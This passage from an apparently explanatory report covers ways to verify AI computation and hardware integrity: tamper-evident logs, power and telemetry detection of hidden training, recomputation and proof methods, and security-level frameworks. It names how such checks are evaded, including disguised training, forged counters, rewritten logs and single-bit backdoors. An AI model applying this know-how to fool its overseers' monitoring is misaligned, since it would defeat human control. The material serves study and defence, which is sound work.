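| r(2) | 12:00, job 17 using 1,000 GPUs | h(2) = H(h(1), r(2)) |
| r(3) | 15:00, job 17 ended | h(3) = H(h(2), r(3)) |

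Suppose that at 16:00 a forger changes "1,000" to "500" in r(2). An auditor who recalculates the hashes will get a different value for h(2) and know something is wrong. The forger can also replace h(2), but then h(3) no longer matches. If the forger replaces h(3) too, every hash in the log is correct again and the auditor finds nothing.

The chain is therefore useful only if someone keeps a copy of the original h(3) where the forger cannot reach it. The copy is 32 bytes long, and a copy of that size could protect three million records equally well. It also helps detect a shortened log. If the forger deletes r(3), the remaining two records still form a valid chain, and only someone who already has h(3) can tell that a record is missing.

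### Keys that change with every record

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), dealt with a machine that works honestly until an intruder takes it over. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere begin with the same secret key, k(1). The machine uses k(1) to calculate an authentication code for the first record, which nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

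k(i+1) = H(k(i))

If an intruder takes over after r(2), the machine holds only k(3). The intruder can calculate k(4) and all later keys but cannot work backwards to k(2), so they cannot write a new version of r(2) with a valid code. The trusted computer still has k(1), so it can calculate every key and check every record.

The intruder can still write whatever they like from r(3) onwards. They can also delete recent records, so Schneier and Kelsey's design requires a closing entry, and a log without one is suspect. The method is better suited to a laboratory guarding against intruders than to a regulator who distrusts the laboratory, because an operator who copied k(1) before the machine erased it could rewrite the whole log at any time.

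### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an early record belongs to a long log, an auditor has to recalculate every hash after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach estimated that this check could require 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their own design needed three kilobytes.

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The logging program hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Let a, b and c be the hashes of r(1), r(2) and r(3). With an odd number of records, the last one waits for a partner, so the root is:

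R₃ = H(H(a, b), c)

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For r(2), the log's operator gives the auditor a and c. The auditor hashes r(2) to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with c, and checks that the final hash matches R₃. The auditor doesn't need to see r(1) or r(3), which may contain trade secrets. The number of hashes in a proof grows very slowly with the number of records, and 27 are enough for 80 million records.

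A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. When a fourth record arrives, with hash d, the new root is:

R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

An auditor who kept R₃ asks for H(a, b), c and d. The first two must give R₃, and all three must give R₄. If they do, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first three records since R₃ was computed.

The largest use of this method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Google engineers published its specification in 2013. When an organisation submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to the log within a set time. If the certificate does not appear by then, the signed promise is evidence against the operator.

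### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, each with valid proofs, and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. The auditor and regulator would discover this only by comparing the logs' roots. Outside parties called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness stores the latest root and signs a new one only after receiving a proof that it is consistent with the old one.

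If there are five witnesses and readers accept only roots signed by at least three, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to do that. For AI records, the witnesses could be an auditor, a regulator, a university and two competing laboratories. They would not learn any secrets from the roots if each record included random data to stop people from testing guesses about its contents.

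Tamper-evident logs do not require much technology. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing a hash of its customers' records every week in the *New York Times*. To change those records undetected, a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper as well.

However, the operator can change a record freely until a witness has a root that covers it, so weekly publication leaves up to a week for forgery. If witnesses receive a new root every minute, the operator has at most a minute to decide which records to falsify. Software written in advance can do that easily, though a person would have little time.

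### A false record with valid hashes

Now suppose that job 17 really used 2,000 GPUs, and that altered firmware on half of them reported those GPUs as idle. The monitoring program writes "12:00, job 17 using 1,000 GPUs" as r(2), as before. It calculates h(2) from this text and h(3) from h(2). The authentication codes are valid, the inclusion proof succeeds, and all five witnesses sign the root, because these checks only detect changes to the log and nobody has altered it.

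The log can even make the false record more persuasive, because an auditor may assume that an unaltered record is true. The forged attestation reports described earlier caused similar confusion because they had valid signatures but described the machine falsely.

Certificate Transparency has the same limitation. Its logs accept a certificate that a dishonest or careless company issued for somebody else's website. They are still useful because the website's real owner can read the log and will recognise a certificate they never requested. AI records usually have no such reader. The people who know how many GPUs job 17 used are the operator's own staff, so a public log would help only if one of them was willing to report a false entry.

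### The lack of sealed logs on accelerators

A log protects a record only after the record enters it. Ideally, the accelerator itself would chain and sign its readings before the administrator's software could access them. Monfared and colleagues concluded in 2026 that even the H100 has no such log, based on a review of what manufacturers offer rather than an experiment. In their view, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode provides basic sealing of telemetry but does not guarantee an accurate account of the resources a job has used.

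A sealed log on the chip would prevent an administrator from resetting or rewriting a count of hours worked, but the administrator could still refuse to hand over the log. The auditor would also have to trust NVIDIA, whose firmware would write the entries, and would have no protection against altered firmware that passed the chip's checks. The log would still be a large improvement, because only a small group with rare skills or access could falsify a reading, rather than everyone with an administrator's password.

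### Partial remedies for false and missing records

**Independent sensors** measure the same thing as the suspect equipment without relying on it. They are independent if one intruder could not change both readings. The pressure controllers at Natanz failed this test, but a microphone in the hall would have passed if nobody had connected it to the plant's network. For AI servers, the obvious candidate is a power meter that the operator cannot configure.

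**One-way transfer** protects records soon after a machine makes them. A data diode is a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, such as a fibre-optic link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the servers send their logs through a diode to storage that different people manage, an intruder on the servers cannot go back through it to alter records that have already arrived. However, the storage cannot send a request for a lost record, so the servers have to number their records and send one at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. A gap in the numbering then shows that a record is missing, and a halt in the regular records signals a crash.

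The log should be stored inside the laboratory's guarded area. If 1,000 accelerators each produced a 100-byte record every ten seconds, sending the log outside would require a connection carrying ten kilobytes per second, enough for the slow theft of weights described earlier. Outside witnesses need only a 32-byte root each minute, far too little data to be useful to a thief.

**Comparing records from different components** can expose a false reading if the attacker controls only some of those components. An intruder might make a busy GPU look idle to the driver while the BMC, which takes its own readings, still reports a hot server with its fans at full speed. The scheduler and the network switches also hold traces of the job. A convincing false record has to agree with all of these at every moment, which is much harder than changing one number.

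The same administrators often have passwords for the driver, the BMC and the scheduler, and iLOBleed shows that a BMC's reports can be false too. Dividing those passwords among separate teams would cost little and make comparing the three components' records more valuable. Even then, the records could agree but all be wrong, or disagree because of a slow clock or a worn-out sensor. An auditor would have to learn which disagreements are normal before treating any as suspicious.

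None of these measures forces an operator to show its records. With a witnessed log, the operator at least cannot deny that r(2) exists, because the root depends on its hash. But an operator could run a second cluster and never connect it to the log, so the auditor also needs an outside inventory of chips, perhaps from the companies that sold them.

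## Tests of checking AI computation without trusting the chip

An auditor who doubts a chip's records can measure the chip from outside or repeat some of its work on another machine. Outside measurements can distinguish training from inference (running a trained model), but they cannot show whether the arithmetic was correct. Repeating the work checks the arithmetic, but only for work that the operator has declared.

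### Recognising training from a power cable

Training draws power in a recognisable pattern. In each step, the accelerators process some data, work out how every weight should change, and then change the weights. Inference needs only the first of these. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that working out the changes takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the data. The weight update is the easiest part to recognise because the GPU is mostly moving data through memory, and its power draw dips.

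Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

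The team also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The software caught at least 99% of three kinds of disguise without prior examples of the kind being tested. It caught only 48% to 88% of the fourth kind, depending on the model, until the team added a rule that looks for the dip during the weight update, which raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

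*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests software that learns what the declared work looks like in the chip's supply current and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including disguised workloads. Running continuously on a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

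The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered queries for less than half an hour. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. A physics simulation would also trigger one. A training run that discarded every weight update, and so left the model unchanged, did trigger one. Because the method cannot distinguish that run from real training, it cannot detect a wrong multiplication.

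The auditor must trust both the probe and the reference, the recording of declared work that the monitor learns from. Inspectors make this recording on the operator's own GPU. If they forget to include a type of declared work, they will notice, because the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever that work runs. But if the operator runs some training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept it and raise no alarm later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

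### Readings from the chip and timed puzzles

Rahman and Tajdari avoided extra equipment by using nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. When they left one GPU model out of the software's examples and tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99% for every model. On the hardest disguised workloads, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the software, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

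These figures hold only if the counter readings are true, and an administrator can forge those readings on current GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need a protected way to read the counters, a signed channel to carry the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Without these, the method suits a cloud company monitoring its customers better than a regulator monitoring the cloud company, because the customers don't control the host.

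Monfared and colleagues assumed that neither the server nor the GPU could be trusted. In their February 2026 experiments, an outside computer sent the GPU puzzles and timed the answers. A GPU that is busy with other work answers late. In another version, the outside computer first filled part of the GPU's memory with random data and later requested a calculation that used it. The answer takes longer if someone has moved the data out to make room for other work.

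Monfared and colleagues tested timed puzzles on NVIDIA chips of the Turing and Hopper generations. On a T4, a language model using about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers more than one using about 2. The auditor has to trust only a clock and an estimate of how long an honest answer should take, but a late answer shows only that the GPU was busy, not what it was doing. The researchers describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Running the puzzles continuously also uses power and computing time that the owner has paid for.

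### One meter for a whole building

Clamping a probe to every GPU would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, and their method tracks the drift.

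With a 1% false alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

However, all the power data came from a simulation. A real building has cooling equipment and backup batteries, and any machine that cycles about once a second could look like training. The result justifies trying the method on a real data centre, but it isn't evidence that the method works there.

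| Study | Hardware | Data | Result on ordinary work | Disguised workloads caught | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours of current | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows | Own probe; reference recording |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest kind; at least 98% with an added rule | Own probe |
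| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% for the hardest kind | The GPU's own readings |
| Monfared and colleagues | Turing and Hopper GPUs | Timed puzzles | Slower answers from busy GPUs | Not a classification test | Own clock; expected times |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None | Simulated building power | At least 96% detected; 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a day | Own meter |

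### How much work a power reading can hide

An agreement might limit the amount of computing instead of the kind. Energy seems a natural measure of this, because every operation uses some:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. This makes it hard to infer the amount of computation from energy use, because a given reading fits either a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

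Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these ranges on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles some number formats faster than the declared format. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a disguised workload that the team tested hid at least 0.41 of capacity. On 10,000 A100s, that would be the work of about 4,100 chips.

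The limit fell to 0.059, or about 590 GPUs out of 10,000, under the tightest conditions the team considered, which included letting the auditor rerun the declared work. All these figures assume that the declared work took place. The team notes that a power meter cannot confirm this, so an auditor also needs some form of recomputation.

### Repeating parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic method. The developer saves regular checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. A checker can then load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and see whether the result matches the next. Jia and colleagues wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to let a developer check work done by outside contractors.

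The match is rarely exact, because different chips round differently. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test in a simple form:

distance between logged and recomputed weights ≤ ε

Honest developers fail if the tolerance ε is too small, but if it is too large, a cheat can invent checkpoints that pass without having done the training. Researchers later forged such proofs, so proof-of-learning in its original form is no longer a safe basis for oversight.

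Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea for regulators who want to know what data a model learned from. They called it proof-of-training-data. Their tolerance is relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between logged and recomputed weights ÷ average distance moved in the segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. If the weights moved ten units during a segment and the recomputed weights end up 0.2 units from the logged ones, the error is about 2%.

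Repeating segments takes a lot of computing, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test that the checker can apply to all of them. A model does slightly better on data it has just been trained on than on similar new data, and this advantage fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data it was supposedly just trained on, the record is suspect. The developer must also commit to the random starting weights and the order of the data before training, so that nobody can choose convenient ones afterwards. In tests on two language models, these checks detected all the published attacks on proof-of-learning and used as little as 1.3% of the computing needed for the original training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a checker using so little computing will almost certainly miss a change to only a few pieces of data.

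### Exact agreement between different GPUs

A checker that could reproduce the weights exactly would not need to allow a margin of error that a forger could exploit. ByteDance does this by replaying training steps on identical chips. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did it across three different NVIDIA GPUs in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

In this method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and then round, which removes most of the differences between their results. But suppose they round to whole numbers, and one GPU gets 2.4999 where the other gets 2.5001. The first rounds to 2 and the second to 3, and the two runs diverge from there. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

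With this log, an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million came out identical on every pair of GPUs. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The language model's log took up about 18 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to store the weights each time. Even so, 100,000 steps would fill 1.8 terabytes, and this model is thousands of times smaller than a frontier one.

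If the results differ, the two sides can find the first step where they diverge. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and they compare the trees from the root down, halving the search each time. With about a million checkpoints, 20 comparisons are enough. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed step to decide who is right.

Because the auditor copies the trainer's rounding, a dishonest trainer can slightly influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this influence is very limited, since the auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but they leave a full analysis to later work. They also leave open how to apply the method to training spread over many machines, which is how laboratories train frontier models.

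### What a random sample can catch

Repeating a whole frontier run would take as much computation as the run itself, so a checker has to repeat a random sample of segments. If a fraction *f* of the segments is wrong and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, or about 95% when *f* is 1% and *k* is 300. The same formula applies to photographing a sample of chips, but repeating segments destroys nothing, and the checker can repeat more later. The number of segments needed for a given *f* hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, repeating 300 is 0.3% of the work.

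This works well against a recurring fault or an operator who skipped much of the training, but it fails against rare changes. If only one of the 100,000 segments is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require repeating 95,000. The backdoor planted with a single bit flip suggests that a saboteur needs only a few well-chosen changes.

The formula also assumes that rerunning a wrong segment always exposes it, but a change smaller than the tolerance will pass even if the checker picks the right segment. The developer must hand over the hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the checker will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare good records for only those segments.

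Checking even one segment of a frontier model's training would also take a group of accelerators, and the auditor would have to own them or trust whoever does. A trillion one-byte weights don't fit in the memory of a single B300 GPU, and training needs several times more memory than the weights alone.

### Rechecking a model's answers

A model's answers are easier to recheck than its training because each answer is a small, separate calculation, but they still vary from run to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Small rounding differences had changed occasional words, and each changed word affected the text after it.

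TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, checks AI computation by comparing intermediate results. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's fixed tolerance is too loose to detect small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits.

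Token-DiFR compares the tokens in the provider's answer with the ones the checker's copy of the model would pick. A model usually picks each token partly at random, but its choices follow from a starting number called a seed, so a provider and checker using the same seed should get the same tokens. In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched. The provider doesn't need to record anything extra, and the checker can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the provider wrote it.

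The team tested the method by deliberately introducing errors. When the provider secretly stored the weights in four bits each instead of 16, the method detected the change almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the provider stored the model's saved calculations on earlier text less precisely. A second version, Activation-DiFR, adds a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate results and needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit weights.

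A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A dishonest provider could produce the answer some other way, run it through the genuine model and send a correct fingerprint. Token-DiFR detects this because it checks that the words follow from the model and the seed.

These checks would be useful even if nobody were cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a software fault at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing its most likely next word and went unnoticed for weeks. The checks could also expose an attacker who had changed a model's weights in memory, if the change affected a good share of the answers. They would catch a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase only if the checker happened to pick an answer to that phrase.

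### Checking the weights themselves

Comparing hashes of the weights would catch even a change that doesn't affect ordinary answers. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, does this. It builds a Merkle tree over the model's files and includes the root in the measurements that its servers attest to. Whenever a server reads a block of weights from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root and refuses to load it if it doesn't match.

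The tree makes the files about 0.8% larger. Loading a model takes about 80% longer, but answering is no slower, because the check doesn't run once the weights are in the GPU's memory. It therefore would not stop a Rowhammer attack, which changes the weights after they have loaded.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose repeating the check while the model is running. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a server's main processor can take several minutes, and the weights first have to be copied back from the GPU. So they calculate the hashes on the GPU, where the weights already are.

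The GPU is then checking itself, so someone who controls it could make it return the expected hash whatever its memory contains. Spoczynski and Melara say that hardware attestation and tamper protection will depend on future Intel technology. For now, the method is good at detecting accidental and clumsy changes.

### Using another company's chips

Recomputation, like duplicate computation inside a training run, fails if both machines make the same mistake. Two chips of the same design may share a design error or a malicious circuit, and both run their maker's driver and libraries.

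Buying the same model of GPU from a different dealer protects an auditor against an operator who has tampered with their own machines, but not against the manufacturer. To guard against the manufacturer too, the auditor's machine should come from another company with its own designers and software, and ideally from a different factory, because TSMC makes chips for many competing firms. An attacker would then have to plant matching faults in two unrelated products.

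Checking the computation on a different chip design requires a looser comparison because rounding differs between designs. These differences are so consistent that Monfared and colleagues propose using them to identify a GPU's model. In the DiFR tests, when an A100 replaced a matching H200, the standard method could no longer reliably detect the smallest deliberate mistakes in one of the three models. The fingerprints also had to be larger. Detecting less precise cached data on earlier text took well under one byte per token on matching H200s, but 7.25 bytes per token with an A100 on one side.

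Those are two generations of one company's product, and a chip from another company would probably differ at least as much in how it rounds. Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log might make the results agree exactly, which would remove the need for a wider tolerance, but they tested it only on NVIDIA cards.

An auditor could also use both kinds of checker, rerunning most of the sampled segments on identical chips and requiring an exact match, then rerunning a few on another company's chips with a wider tolerance. This would expose a large fault common to every copy of a chip, but both checks could still miss a small fault that appears only with rare inputs.

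### Proofs that need no second computer

A cryptographic proof avoids the problem of choosing a second chip. The operator's machine produces the result along with a proof that it followed the stated calculation. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation, and even a compromised chip would find it practically impossible to forge a proof for a wrong result. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret from whoever checks it.

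Producing these proofs is still far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about three days. An earlier system needs about 30 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights.

Training is even harder to check. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 method that took 22 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 pictures, for an image classifier with ten million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take more than four years, and a model with a trillion weights is about 100,000 times larger. Srivastava and colleagues' own method trained and audited a similar step in six seconds.

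Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation. Even with a valid proof, an auditor therefore still has to confirm by other means that the model in the proof is the one the laboratory actually uses.

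## Threat assessments and the integrity checks that laboratories could adopt

Monitoring and recomputation check for tampering in machines already in use. A laboratory would rather keep compromised hardware out, but it has to decide how much to spend on preventing an attack that has no publicly known case in an AI laboratory. Nobody knows how often such attacks happen, so the published advice relies mostly on expert judgement.

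### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included an attack route if it found public evidence of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts said they knew of unpublished cases. It averaged the experts' estimates of how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so some scores may reflect very few opinions.

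Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A laboratory has reached a level if it could probably stop an operation by attackers of that class.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
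| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The budget limit rises a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5. New masks for an advanced chip cost millions of dollars, so one batch altered to include a hardware trojan could use up much of a level 4 budget but only a small part of a level 5 one. Firmware attacks are far cheaper, and a criminal group at level 3 could exploit many of the known flaws in management controllers.

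A laboratory can test its defences by hiring professionals to imitate a level 3 attack, but not a level 5 attack, because only a few governments have the necessary people and secret methods. Any claim to have reached level 5 will therefore depend partly on judgement.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips and suppliers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In version 0.1 of its standard, published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on requirements that take years to meet. They mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research.

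An accelerator that handles such a model would have to:

- prove its identity with a factory-installed key that the host machine cannot read
- decide for itself which parts of its memory the host can reach
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators
- run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out each operation in a model
- detect physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and possibly erase its secrets in response.

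Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. This is a serious weakness, because the TEE.fail team extracted signing keys from that environment. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for another kind of accelerator, does not require trusting the main processor, which shows that the dependence is avoidable.

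Even with signed code, a compromised host could also run approved operations in an order that leaks data, though each operation is harmless alone. No current chip solves this problem. The chip could check the order, or developers could merge several operations into one program and check it as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach would work for normal training, or whether any accelerator that meets their requirements will be on sale in time.

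The recommendations on suppliers come mostly from existing NIST guidance. A laboratory should keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and make them pass its security requirements on to their own subcontractors. It should also use several suppliers where the market allows, which is difficult for leading accelerators. Finding several suppliers is easier for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, so the draft standard requires two of these devices in series, from different companies.

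### Whether to spend on hardware early

The argument for spending early is that chips take a long time to change. A maker has to include a security feature before it sends the finished design to the factory, and a customer who asks later must wait for another generation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national programme with hardware security as one of five priorities, so that the United States has the option of level 5 protection if it becomes strategically important. Osborne goes further and argues that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chips it runs on. That is strictly true, but a model's integrity also depends on the administrators who control the machines.

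The argument for spending on other defences first is that attackers have easier options than compromising chips or firmware. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required tampering with hardware. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI researchers still sometimes keep model weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common.

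An intruder can also enter a laboratory's network through a flaw in a supplier's software, without touching the laboratory's chips. Such a break-in might reach only business systems. If laboratories keep their weights well separated from those systems, a determined thief will have more reason to attack the hardware that holds the weights.

Better chips would not protect all valuable information, because some can be stolen without attacking a computer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model, and a person could pass on some of those techniques in a short conversation.

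A laboratory with a limited budget should first deal with passwords, insiders and third-party software, which are more likely to cause a loss today. An administrator's stolen password can also be the first step towards altering firmware. The laboratory should still talk to chip makers in the meantime. It can tighten its password rules within days, but a feature left out of a chip's design may be missing for as long as the laboratory uses that chip. Asking for the feature during design costs little compared with buying the chips.

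### Checks from purchase to retirement

A laboratory can review suppliers before it buys anything. NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161, covers matters such as who owns a supplier, where it makes its products and how it protects them from tampering. Such reviews are common in government contracting, but they depend heavily on what suppliers disclose and would probably miss a dishonest employee at an otherwise honest supplier.

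Seals and trusted carriers make it harder to open a server unnoticed during shipping. Some computer makers sign a list of the parts in each machine as it leaves the factory, and the buyer's software compares the list with the parts it finds on arrival. NIST demonstrated this on laptops and servers in a 2022 guide, SP 1800-34. The comparison can catch a swapped disk or network card, but it would miss a part that reports a false identity or an extra component that doesn't report one at all, like the chips in Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro.

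The SL5 draft calls for acceptance tests on a sample of accelerators when they arrive. Testers would check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. None of these tests damages the chip, so a laboratory could run them automatically on all 10,000 accelerators in a delivery instead of a few hundred. The tests would find a chip with a missing or broken protection, but not a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger or malicious firmware signed with the maker's own key. Thiergart and colleagues also call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical parts. Imaging a chip's circuits destroys the chip, so this method suits only a small sample.

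The laboratory can then compare each device's firmware with a known-good copy from the maker. This works best if inspectors read the storage chip directly with separate equipment, because altered firmware can report false information about itself, as it did in the HPE servers infected with iLOBleed. Reading thousands of devices this way would take a long time, so most owners rely on software that queries the running machine. Even a perfect match shows only that the device holds what the maker released, which may itself have flaws.

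**Caliptra** is an open design for a root of trust inside a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022, and the project publishes the circuit description and the firmware. It protects the chip's identity, measures the first firmware to load and signs the measurements. Version 2 adds signatures intended to resist quantum computers, a protection that the H100's identity key lacks.

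Caliptra's design is published, so anyone can check it for mistakes, whereas the H100 uses NVIDIA's own closed design. Caliptra would therefore leave a buyer with less to take on trust. The buyer would still have to trust the manufacturer, because a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. The rest of the chip can also remain secret, and the manufacturer still decides which firmware to sign.

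Once a server is in use, the owner needs a way to repair altered firmware. Under NIST's SP 800-193, published in 2018, a device should accept only authorised changes, detect corruption, and restore itself to a sound state. Restoration requires a protected backup, and the code that performs it must not depend on the firmware it is replacing, because an implant in that firmware could otherwise fake its own removal. Server makers already sell equipment designed to these guidelines, but a buyer has to check each component, since a server with a protected main board may still contain an unprotected network card. Recovery also fails if the backup contains the flaw that let the attacker in.

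Regular attestation, which current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs support, can catch firmware that changed at a restart but not an attack on a running program. Laboratories should also repeat the acceptance tests after repairs, because operators replace faulty GPUs throughout a long training run and an attacker could target the spare parts if they receive less scrutiny than the original delivery.

When a laboratory retires hardware, its main task is to remove secrets. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but disks and management controllers can keep data and passwords. NIST's SP 800-88 describes how to erase or destroy storage. A retired processor may also still hold a valid signing key, so any overseer who keeps a list of approved processors has to remove it from the list. Otherwise, whoever buys the machine second-hand could extract the key and forge reports. The laboratory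 can also photograph the circuits of retired chips to look for trojans, without losing anything it still needs. Finding one would be too late to protect work already done on those chips, but the laboratory would know which results to distrust.

### What the companies have published

Anthropic has given the most detail about some of its defences. In May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls for model weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on outbound traffic and on which programs can run. Its security target at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that singled out the company, the attackers most likely to attempt hardware tampering. The following month, it published research with the security company now called Irregular on running models inside attested environments, but this does not show that Anthropic protects its own models this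 way.

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed that accelerators should prove their identity and that weights should stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. It also suggested research into better ways to verify the supply chain. These were proposals for the industry, not a description of OpenAI's own servers.

Google has more control over its hardware because it designs its own accelerators and many of its servers. It has said since 2017 that its Titan security chips check firmware as a server starts and give the machine an identity. Microsoft has published the design of Cerberus, a separate security chip that checks the firmware on a server's board and follows SP 800-193. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether the checks are switched on in every machine that trains a frontier model.

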